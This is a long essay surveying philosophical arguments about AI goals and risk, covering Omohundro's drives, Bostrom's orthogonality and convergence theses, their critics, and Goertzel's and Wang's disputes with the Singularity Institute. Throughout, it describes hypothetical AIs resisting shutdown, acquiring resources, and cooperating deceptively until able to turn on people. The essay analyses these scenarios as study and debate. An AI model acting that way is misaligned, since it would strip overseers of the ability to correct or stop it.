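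Clinger, the system that passed every vocational exam in order to stay employed, had an unusual final goal. Omohundro's argument suggests that the choice of final goal doesn't matter much here. A machine whose goal is to play chess can also try to stay on, because it can't play once it is shut off.

The argument depends on his definition. The definition doesn't specify the goal, so the conclusion covers nearly every goal, but it does require the system to choose its actions by their effect on that goal. The employment test has no such requirement. A machine might do every job on Nilsson's list without pursuing anything beyond its current task, and the argument would not apply to that machine.

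People could accept the definition and still reject the conclusion. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls expecting audiences to agree that there was a problem and start looking for safe designs. Instead, some people stood up and shouted at him, red in the face, although he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic.

### Bostrom's two theses

Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, turned these ideas into a philosophical argument. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he began by warning against assuming that an artificial mind would resemble a human one. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved.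 An AI need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular island or to calculate the digits of pi.

His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity for instrumental reasoning, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An agent can use this skill in pursuit of any goal.
3. Almost any level of intelligence could therefore go with almost any final goal. This is the *orthogonality thesis*.
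4. Some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This is the *instrumental convergence thesis*.
5. A superintelligent agent could be powerful enough to succeed, even at people's expense.
6. People therefore can't assume that such an agent would be safe just because it was intelligent, or because its final goal sounded harmless.

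"Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. If one axis shows intelligence and the other shows final goals, an agent could be at almost any point. Bostrom wrote "more or less any" because there are exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He added in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It might still be hard to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal, including one that respects people.

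Bostrom's list of instrumental goals largely matches Omohundro's drives. It consists of self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which an instrumental goal doesn't require. Most people, for example, file their tax returns to avoid trouble, without feeling any drive to do so.

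Bostrom added further qualifications. Software that can copy itself might have no reason to preserve a particular copy, as long as something goes on pursuing its goal. An agent with reliable expert advisers might not need to become more intelligent. Omohundro had argued that self-improving systems would remove their inconsistencies, because others could exploit them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could waste a lot of money travelling in circles. Bostrom thought an agent might lose little by staying inconsistent if it didn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit it.

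Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to count them again and again, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a downside or it had something better to do.

Neither thesis is very alarming without the other. If only orthogonality were true, a machine might have the goal of calculating pi and never bother anyone. Convergence alone would be compatible with every superintelligent machine being benevolent and acquiring resources in order to help people. Together, the theses imply that a machine could have calculating pi as its only goal and still have a reason to take the resources people need. It might also treat people as a threat. Good behaviour early on would be little evidence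 of its final goal. Bostrom noted that such a machine could cooperate for as long as cooperation produced more digits, then turn on people once it expected to do better without them.

### How much the definition does

Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at finding means, which makes the orthogonality thesis nearly true by definition, much as the Singularity Institute's optimization definition would. He was open about this choice, and discussed a man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom replied that it need not be *unintelligent*, since the man could be excellent at scheduling his surgeries for Tuesdays.

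Bostrom treated morality in the same way. He allowed that there may be objective moral facts, and that any fully rational agent may understand and act on them. A machine could still be superb at instrumental reasoning while lacking whatever else full rationality requires. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with nearly any moral philosophy, but partly because Bostrom defined "intelligence" to exclude everything that might contradict the thesis.

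David Chalmers had treated the matter as more open in 2010. He contrasted two views. On David Hume's, values are independent of rationality, so a perfectly rational system could value anything. On Immanuel Kant's, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers also saw a drawback, since later machines might reject the values people had given earlier ones. He leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He thought designers could certainly build at least limited systems that keep goals separate from reasoning, but it wasn't obvious to him that every AI would work this way, or that people do.

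Bostrom drew support from Hume, who held that a belief about what is good can't move anyone to act without some desire. But he didn't want to depend on Hume, so he argued that even if moral beliefs can motivate, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring them. He also defended his definition on practical grounds, since anyone who wants to predict what a machine will do needs to know how good it is at achieving its goals, and a machine that fails a philosopher's test of rationality could still be very powerful.

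This is a good reason to use the definition, but it leaves open the factual question of whether anyone could build a machine that has so much instrumental skill but lacks whatever might make rational beings moral.

### Arguing from possible machines

Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong took up this question the following year in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He thought that even "intelligence" had too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term, but he kept the familiar word and used it to mean only an agent's ability to achieve its goals effectively in general situations. The wording affects which claims sound plausible. Armstrong observed that people might believe that all rational beings would come to share a morality, but that it seems ridiculous to say that all "superefficient algorithms" would end up performing the same task. He quoted an online commentator who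 asked how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

Armstrong defended a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any final goal. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent could hardly use them, for example because it would need 20 years to check what its goal was.

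Armstrong's first argument uses AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which will maximise any reward signal. AIXI can't exist, but Armstrong imagined a similar agent with unlimited computing power and some goal, G. This agent tries to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue G. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent machine could have this goal has to say that the agent would fail, and that a human society would also fail even if it had a million years, vast resources and a strong incentive to build such a machine. Armstrong found these claims extraordinary.

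He then considered machines that people might actually build. If a machine has a separate utility function, its designers can replace it, as Yudkowsky had noted. If it doesn't, they might start from human motives, which already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. They could also build a machine in which one part rewards or punishes another, much as an employer pays people to write press releases they disagree with.

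His strongest argument about superintelligent machines involves an *oracle*, a system that accurately predicts the consequences of different actions. Someone could connect the oracle to a human-level AI with some goal G. The AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the action that best achieved G. Together, they would form a superintelligent system with goal G. To rule this out, a critic has to explain why only systems with certain goals could have access to accurate predictions.

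The oracle argument supports orthogonality with more than definitions, because it describes a way to combine great ability with an arbitrary goal. It isn't a proof, and a critic could reply that nobody knows how to build an oracle that would answer such questions for anyone who asked. Armstrong himself said that his arguments made the thesis more likely for machines people could build, but did not prove it. He thought the thesis was mainly useful to designers as a warning that high intelligence would not guarantee good goals.

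### Does the argument use two meanings of intelligence?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom meant it but deny that it supports his conclusion about risk. Müller knew the argument well, having surveyed AI experts with Bostrom and edited the journal issue that contained *The Superintelligent Will*.

Müller and Michael Cannon reconstruct the argument for existential risk as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine beyond human control would need *general* intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, while the orthogonality thesis concerns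 only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

People with general intelligence can reconsider their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might wonder whether counting was worthwhile and stop. A chess program can't do this, but it also knows nothing about power stations or the psychology of its opponents, so it is no threat. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this would never consider whether winning matters. In their example, a superintelligent Go program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not that some things are more important than winning. They call it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

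The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that makes paperclips can ask whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard it should nearly always keep its present goal. It might switch to protect its paperclips if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy them unless it did.

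Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. For example, a more intelligent person is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means only "more games won" to the Go program, the program is right to reject the statement that, all else being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking one.

He admits that this reply assumes "better" has no meaning independent of an agent's goals, and that his picture of stable final goals is partly in dispute. He thinks moral reflection would save people only if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Even if all three held, the true morality might not favour human survival. If only pleasure mattered, a moral machine might convert everyone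 into whatever matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström is right that the line isn't arbitrary. Every thought that Müller and Cannon's Go program can use affects how many games it wins. But his reply works best for a machine with one definite final goal. People don't obviously have one, and a machine that learned from people might not either. So the dispute over two meanings of intelligence becomes one about which kind of machine engineers will build. Müller and Cannon themselves warn that an AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage.

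Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also defends orthogonality against its critics. He argues that critics must show that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals, not only that the system is good at moral reasoning. He adds that the current state of AI research gives further reasons to think a superintelligence could have bad goals.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts orthogonality and observes that AGI, on most working definitions, is "a capability claim" that implies nothing about which goals a system pursues. It assigns judging whether a goal deserves pursuit to a separate part of the system, which it calls wisdom. Müller and Cannon would count the same ability as part of general intelligence. Under either name, a designer would have to make sure that the machine had this ability and used it well.

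### Learning to be ethical

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen offers a more optimistic argument that starts from Bostrom's own assumptions. He questions whether a superintelligent machine could have a complicated goal fixed in advance, and his argument doesn't need a richer definition of intelligence.

Even the goal "maximise paperclips" is vague. A programmer would have to decide whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether an object still counts as a paperclip if nobody is left to use it. No programmer could answer every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was. Bostrom agreed that machines would have to learn complex human values, and one of his proposals drew on Daniel Dewey's value learners.

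Learning a *final* goal is puzzling, though. To judge that one final goal is better than another, a machine needs a standard, and that standard looks like its real final goal. Petersen proposes that the machine aim for *coherence*, a good fit among all its goals and beliefs. People seem to do something similar. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, he has arguably improved his goals instead of finding a better means to an old one.

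To be coherent over time, a machine must cooperate with its future selves. But software can copy and rewrite itself, so its future selves are not sharply distinct from its descendants. Petersen argues that the machine is not sharply distinct from its designers either, and that it would see them as predecessors whose aims help determine its own. If they built it to make paperclips, they wanted paperclips that hold paper together, so a world without people or paper would not be what they had in mind. The designers' goals also overlap with other people's. Petersen thinks a machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

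The least convincing step in Petersen's argument is the one from understanding the designers' goals to sharing them. People can learn that natural selection shaped them to reproduce and still use contraception. Petersen allows an exception for simple goals. If a designer could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and range of sizes, and this was enough to produce a superintelligence, he thinks people "would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and agrees with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

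Bostrom and Petersen could share a definition of intelligence and still disagree about how likely a good outcome was, because they differed over how a machine would come to have its goals.

### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis doesn't show how likely bad goals are. An online essay, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, says its defenders argue that bad goals are theoretically possible and then write as though they were probable. The name may encourage this, because many people understand "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", which would mean that more intelligent machines are no more likely to have good goals than less intelligent ones. The essay finds the same ambiguity in Armstrong's paper, though Armstrong acknowledged that a particular team would build the first AIs and would probably aim for a narrow range of goals. If that team is competent, the goals of all other possible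 machines may not matter much.

Some critics argue that the way intelligence develops favours certain goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. Animals evolved to learn whatever helped them survive and flourish, so their intelligence was never neutral between goals. This is a fair description of animals, and Bostrom said much the same about aliens, but it would apply to an AI only if the AI developed in a similar way. Even then, the values it acquired might serve only its own survival.

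*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts this last point. It argues that among machines that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to outlast those that value paperclips. If so, final goals would not vary freely in practice. But the essay does not claim that the surviving machines would be compatible with human beings, so someone could reject orthogonality on these grounds and remain just as worried about AI risk.

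Instrumental convergence is supposed to help with the question of likelihood, because it predicts similar behaviour from machines with many different goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how much it really predicts. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he assigns them at random without favouring any outcome, then asks whether most agents would seek power.

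Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. Behind the first it can pick any of three outcomes, and behind the second there is only a fourth. If the agent's ranking of the four is random, its favourite is behind the first door three times out of four. Most agents would therefore choose the door with more options, even if their goals differed. But if each door leads to two different outcomes, nobody can predict the choice without knowing the agent's goals.

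Tarsney proves that power is a convergent instrumental goal in some sense, but that in many situations no measure of power can rank all the agent's options. The prediction that an agent will seek power becomes more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would let it bring about almost any outcome. This condition fits Bostrom's superintelligence better than a machine with many equally capable rivals. Sharadin (2024) raises a further difficulty in *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence*, which is that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal.

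Even a strong tendency to seek power would not make disaster likely if designers could reliably remove it. Tarsney points out that the argument for catastrophe also assumes that alignment is difficult, or at least that designers can't be confident of success before they deploy a machine, and he isn't sure this is true. Neither of Bostrom's theses implies this assumption, and the case for a separate research programme depends on it more than on any other. Ben Goertzel doubted instead that a highly intelligent machine would be likely to keep a goal as stupid as making paperclips.

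## Ben Goertzel: a goal-neutral definition and safety learned by building

Goertzel's definition of intelligence gave him no basis for calling a goal stupid. It counts a system as intelligent if it achieves complex goals in complex environments, and in 2012 he explained that any complex goal counted. His example was a machine that reshapes every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse.

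In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel debated Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. They started from a list of shared beliefs, including that AGI was likely within the century, that it could destroy humanity, and that making it go well would take careful effort. Muehlhauser also pointed out that his optimization definition of intelligence, like Goertzel's definition, treats an agent's goals as logically independent of its ability to achieve them.

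They still disagreed about safety. The institute thought somebody had to work out how to give an AGI safe goals before anyone built one. Goertzel was already trying to build one, and expected to learn how to make it safe along the way. Comparing them is a good test of whether the definition mattered, though the two men also differed in other ways. Muehlhauser suspected that their deepest disagreement was about how to reason. He saw probability theory as the ideal that any reasoner should approximate. Goertzel used it in his own software, but knew of no proof that it was the best guide for a mind with limited computing power.

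### Goertzel's ties to the institute

Goertzel knew the institute's arguments well. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky visited his New York company, Webmind, in 2000. Webmind was trying to build AGI, and Yudkowsky hoped to persuade the staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. He also showed Goertzel a programming language called Flare, which he was developing to build AGI himself.

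In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's next company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from Novamente's code. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. In the same year that the institute helped fund this project, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should proceed with a design without knowing it was safe.

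The arrangement faded after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as head of the institute. Once the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

### The Scary Idea

In October 2010 Goertzel explained his disagreement in a blog post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", which IEET, a futurist think tank, also published. Many readers of an earlier post about OpenCog had warned in the comments that the project could kill everyone. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust.

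The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to wipe out the human race. Goertzel agreed that this could happen in the worst case, but not that it was likely. He couldn't find a clear written argument for it, so he put one together from the institute's writings and from conversations:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
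2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might quickly end up with little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. The machine would improve itself over and over, become vastly more intelligent, and leave people little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

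Goertzel thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted all four premises. He found the first "reasonably plausible" but wasn't convinced of it. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would discourage a machine from crushing other minds, but he was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

He was much more doubtful about the other three. He considered human values fairly robust because they had already changed a great deal and taken many forms. (But everyone who passed those values on had a human brain, so the history of human values may be a poor guide to giving them to a machine.) He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on whether a takeoff from an apparently friendly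 AGI would end well, because that would depend on features of the machine that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early versions.

The first of the four premises is that a capable mind could have almost any goals, which makes it the closest to the definition of intelligence. It is also the premise Goertzel came closest to accepting. He rejected the conclusion mainly because of his beliefs about human values and the speed of progress, and a definition of intelligence doesn't settle either question.

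He also thought the first premise was irrelevant. In 2010 he argued about it with Anna Salamon of the institute during her guest lecture to a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, because a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care and make it part of society. Salamon retreated to the claim that even a small risk of extinction called for great caution, which he thought was much weaker.

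Goertzel was right that the range of all possible minds reveals little about the few that people will try to build. But the institute could drop the argument about random minds and still worry that designers would aim for human values and narrowly miss. That worry depends on the second premise, and neither side had much evidence about it.

In March 2012 Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He promised to try to formalise the arguments, then write up the case for whatever he ended up believing. Goertzel said he would stop his work if anyone gave him a rational argument that it would probably be destructive, but not because of somebody else's intuition.

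### Proof and experiment

Even if the Scary Idea was right, Goertzel doubted that anyone could meet its demand for provable safety. A proof about a real machine has to assume that current physics is correct, and physicists sometimes revise their theories. The proof would also need a mathematical description of "safety" or "Friendliness", and Goertzel thought these ideas were too vague and changeable to describe mathematically. People understand human values largely through practice and empathy, so he expected an AGI to learn them best by spending time with people, but the results of such learning are hard to guarantee.

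Goertzel also doubted that a provably safe AGI could run on a real computer. He had sketched a design called GOLEM, which was meant to keep its original goals while rewriting itself, and he considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public. But it needed far too much computing power to be practical, and he suspected that any AGI with realistic resources would be unpredictable to some degree. He was still critical of the idea in May 2024, when he answered a paper on guaranteed safe AI with a post called "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

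In 2010 Goertzel proposed studying safety by experiment. Researchers would build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters, robot butlers and helpers for scientists. They would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, and gradually develop a theory of both. People would then decide what to do next. They might go ahead with a superhuman machine, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny", a somewhat superhuman system that would watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies from getting out of control.

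Goertzel took the problem of goals seriously. He called AGI ethics "a Very Important Problem" and wanted researchers to work on it, but he thought theory and experiment had to develop together. Shane Legg had also doubted abstract theories of safety, although he was more worried about extinction than Goertzel was.

If progress is gradual, Goertzel's plan has an advantage over proof. Researchers don't need a mathematical definition of bad behaviour to notice that a robot butler is behaving badly and fix it. But as Goertzel acknowledged, anyone who accepts the Scary Idea will fear that an early system might take off during the experiments. People would then learn that the system was unsafe too late to change it. The choice between proof and experiment therefore depends heavily on whether people could survive early mistakes.

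Goertzel thought a long delay would also lead to deaths, because he expected advanced AGI to cure diseases and greatly extend human life. In reply to the commenter who had mentioned the Holocaust, he joked that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma". He was more afraid of people using early AGI for mass destruction than of a hard takeoff.

### Is Mickey Mouse a stupid goal?

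Goertzel gave Muehlhauser the Mickey Mouse example and immediately said that it bothered him. He felt that the goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". He wanted an account of intelligence that could explain why some goals are more stupid than others.

Muehlhauser didn't know what it meant to call a goal stupid. If a machine's utility function gives the highest score to a universe full of Mickey Mouse images, then making them is the intelligent thing for it to do. Goertzel could call the goal stupid by the standard of his own goals, but "stupid" would then not mean the opposite of "intelligent" as either of them had defined it.

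Goertzel answered that Muehlhauser was simply insisting on his own view of intelligence. As a mathematician, Goertzel didn't think anything had a single right definition. He had provisionally adopted his own definition of intelligence because it helped him build AGI, and he now thought that any definition based on achieving goals missed something. He predicted that in a hundred years the smartest beings on Earth would have a rigorous theory of intelligence that made Muehlhauser's remark look like rubbish.

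Muehlhauser offered to stop using the word. He asked instead whether a machine far better than any human at achieving complex goals would decide to change its utility function if that function favoured Mickey Mouse. He thought it would not, because of Omohundro's argument that machines protect their goals.

This was a question about how machines behave, so a definition couldn't answer it. Goertzel suspected that no such machine was possible. Working out every action from an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would have to rely partly on other processes, as people rely on habits and unconscious thoughts. Those processes would interact with the world in complicated ways, and the machine might gradually drift away from some goals and towards others. Goertzel had a strong intuition that it would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument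 for this, but said the institute had none for its view either, although it paid people to think about such things full time.

He then suggested that a stupid goal is one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and change even its highest goals in the light of experience.

This definition doesn't help with safety as much as Goertzel needed. If machines that revise their goals rarely end up filling the universe with Mickey Mouse images, one disaster is avoided, but they might also rarely end up caring about people, and then caring about people would count as stupid too. Goertzel needed a separate reason to think these changes in goals would be good for humanity, and his main reason was that people would raise the machine well.

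### Omohundro's drives without competitors

Goertzel also rejected Omohundro's argument about AI drives. He thought it relied on evolution and worked only for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to what he called a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less separate from one another than people are.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, April 2012), Muehlhauser agreed that a future of separate, competing AGIs was unlikely, but said the argument had only ever required a system that makes plans to achieve its final goals.

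Muehlhauser was right on this point, since Omohundro's chess robot has no rivals, only an owner who wants to unplug it. But Goertzel had a better objection to Bostrom, who had inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue certain instrumental goals because these help with a "wide range" of final goals. Goertzel pointed out that a wide range might still leave out most of the machines people would actually build. He would have accepted the inference if the instrumental goals had been useful for nearly all feasible goals, but he didn't believe they were.

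Goertzel made the same kind of objection to the orthogonality thesis. It might be true in principle, he said, "but who cares"? He proposed instead an Interdependency Thesis, that in the actual world minds at different levels of intelligence tend to have different kinds of final goals. If someone built a superintelligent machine to calculate the digits of pi, he expected it to end up with a less idiotic goal. One reader of the dialogue replied that pi was a terrible example, because people have happily devoted their lives to it.

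When Muehlhauser suggested talking about "optimization power" instead of intelligence, Goertzel compared him to a dog that thinks of a human being as an "eating and mating power". Eating and mating explain little of what people do, and Goertzel doubted that optimization would explain most of what a superhuman mind did. By the end of the dialogue, which had begun with his goal-neutral definition, he was questioning whether goals were the right way to describe such a mind at all.

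In his closing remarks, Goertzel said that intuition was guiding the reasoning on both sides. The people at the institute felt sure that AGI would kill everyone, and he felt sure that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent, but each side could only really show that its prediction was plausible. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping somebody else's takes a much better argument or a lot of hysteria.

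### From achieving goals to open-ended intelligence

In *Superintelligence*, an essay reviewing Bostrom's book of the same main title, Goertzel (2015) traced his definition to his first book, *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993). He still found it useful as a "working definition" for building AGI, but doubted that it would seem relevant to his AGI descendants in a thousand years.

He now preferred *open-ended intelligence*, a concept from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. In their view, intelligence is a process in which many different interacting parts become better coordinated and form new wholes, without any goal given in advance. An open-ended intelligence has goals, but it revises them, invents new ones and sometimes suddenly drops a long-held one. Goertzel thought human beings were like this. As children develop, they get better at achieving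 what they already want, and they also become interested in completely different things. A machine that maximised its original goal forever could not develop this way.

He also compared the orthogonality thesis to the claim that, under the laws of thermodynamics, a person's head could in principle reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, which nobody worries about. He argued that real AGIs would develop from systems that people had designed, taught and used, so other possible minds mattered little in practice. In 2010 he had named Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea. He now thought Bostrom had written a more careful version of it, showing that doom was possible while hinting throughout that it was likely.

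By then Goertzel accepted several of the claims behind the institute's conclusion. He agreed that superintelligence was very likely possible, that self-improving machines were a likely route to it, and that their future would be very hard to predict. He also agreed that an AGI that started with human-friendly goals and could modify itself freely would probably end up with different ones. He only partly agreed that the new goals would have little in common with human values, and he mostly rejected the conclusion that humanity would probably die out. He suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine might go somewhere people can't detect and leave them alone.

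If an AGI's goals will probably change, giving it good ones at the start doesn't guarantee safety, however well people raise it. Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to find a design that keeps its goals. Goertzel thought no real intelligence worked that way, and that people should try to take part in the machine's development instead. He accepted that this offered no guarantees, but said humanity had never had any. He imagined a caveman arguing that farming could kill everybody and that it was better to be safe.

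Goertzel also changed his mind about competition between AIs. In 2012 he allowed that Omohundro's drives might hold among AIs that competed for resources. In 2015 he argued that the winners might be machines that did not try to preserve themselves or their goals, because a machine that will only build successors like itself has fewer designs to choose from than one that will build anything powerful. This may be right, but it isn't reassuring, because a machine that succeeds by building the most powerful successor it can has no obvious reason to make that successor kind.

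Goertzel rejected the Scary Idea in 2010, when he still defined intelligence by the achievement of any complex goal, and again in 2015, when he thought intelligence included changing one's goals. He gave much the same advice both times, which was to build AGI openly and thoughtfully and learn from early systems. The new view gave him a better explanation of why a fixed and foolish goal was unlikely, but he had reached his conclusion without it.

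### Raising "mind children"

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Goertzel said his answer was largely the same as in 2010. He agreed that nobody could rule out human extinction, but saw no good reason to think it likely. He said the book's central philosophical mistake was treating intelligence as pure mathematical optimization, because real minds also have bodies, experiences and relationships.

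Goertzel offered two pieces of evidence that intelligence and values go together in practice. The first is that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and tend to show more warmth, and humans tend to have broader compassion than most other mammals. The second is that training can influence how large language models behave, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values.

The evidence from animals is weak. Much of mammals' warmth could come from feeding and looking after their young rather than from intelligence, and an AI wouldn't share that history. The evidence from language models is more relevant because it concerns machines that people have built. But it shows that training can change a machine's values, which is compatible with orthogonality. Trainers who can improve those values can presumably also make them worse.

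Goertzel also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. One of his readers pointed out that their claim was narrower and covered only superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques. Goertzel himself doesn't expect language models to become AGI. He is building a system called Hyperon, which is supposed to be capable of reflection and moral agency, and he wants many people to develop and govern AGI together. He thinks a machine governed by thousands or millions of people is less likely to have narrow and destructive goals than one that belongs to a single company or army.

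In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, still calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares "extremely incorrect". But he agrees with Amodei and the executives who supported him that the risks are real and that people are developing AI without adequate care, though he also suspects them of self-interest and elitism. In his view, any mind has to balance keeping its identity with growing beyond it, and evil arises when it loses that balance, usually while struggling with others over limited resources. On this view, competition between AI companies is itself a safety problem, even if everyone means well.

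In a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest" and compared alignment to good parenting. He predicted AGI by 2029 and expected superintelligence to follow within months. He had never ruled out a fast takeoff, but he now expects one and remains optimistic, so his view of how fast AI will improve can't fully explain his view of the risk. If he is right about the speed, people will have to do most of the alignment work before AI reaches human level.

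## Pei Wang and Richard Loosemore: motivation as part of intelligence

Like Goertzel, Pei Wang compared making an AGI safe to bringing up a child. Goertzel's definition of intelligence allowed any goal, but Wang thought the comparison followed from what intelligence is. He and Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, rejected the idea of a very intelligent machine that serves one fixed goal forever. Both concluded that the Singularity Institute was worrying about a kind of AGI that nobody would succeed in building.

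### Intelligence under limits

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. He already used the idea in *Artificial Intelligence* (2006), which criticized mainstream AI for working on separate problems instead of general-purpose systems. In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he describes intelligence as a system's ability to "achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources".

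"Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". A pocket calculator's memory is limited but sufficient for the sums it accepts. An intelligent system has to deal with problems it doesn't know how to solve, which can arrive at any moment, and it never has time to consider everything it knows. Many AI researchers complain that people stop calling a task AI as soon as a program can do it. Wang thinks this is fair, because once somebody has found an algorithm for the task, ordinary computation is enough.

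Under Wang's definition, AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, doesn't count as intelligent because it has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter had called resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argued, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. They added that if a rat could reason as well as a human being, nobody would rate it above the human for having a smaller brain. Wang answered in his book that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, whichever kind is called "intelligent". He also denied that a limited system necessarily becomes more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources. If he is right, we may learn little about real machines from theorems about AIXI, however powerful those machines become.

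### How a system comes to want new things

Wang's definition mentions goals but doesn't require them to change. A machine that kept one final goal forever and adapted only its beliefs and methods could apparently satisfy it. Wang expects goals to change because of his account of how a system with insufficient knowledge and resources has to work. He has been building that account into a program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), since the mid-1980s, according to *Pei Wang*, a profile by Digital Futures, a Swedish research centre he has visited.

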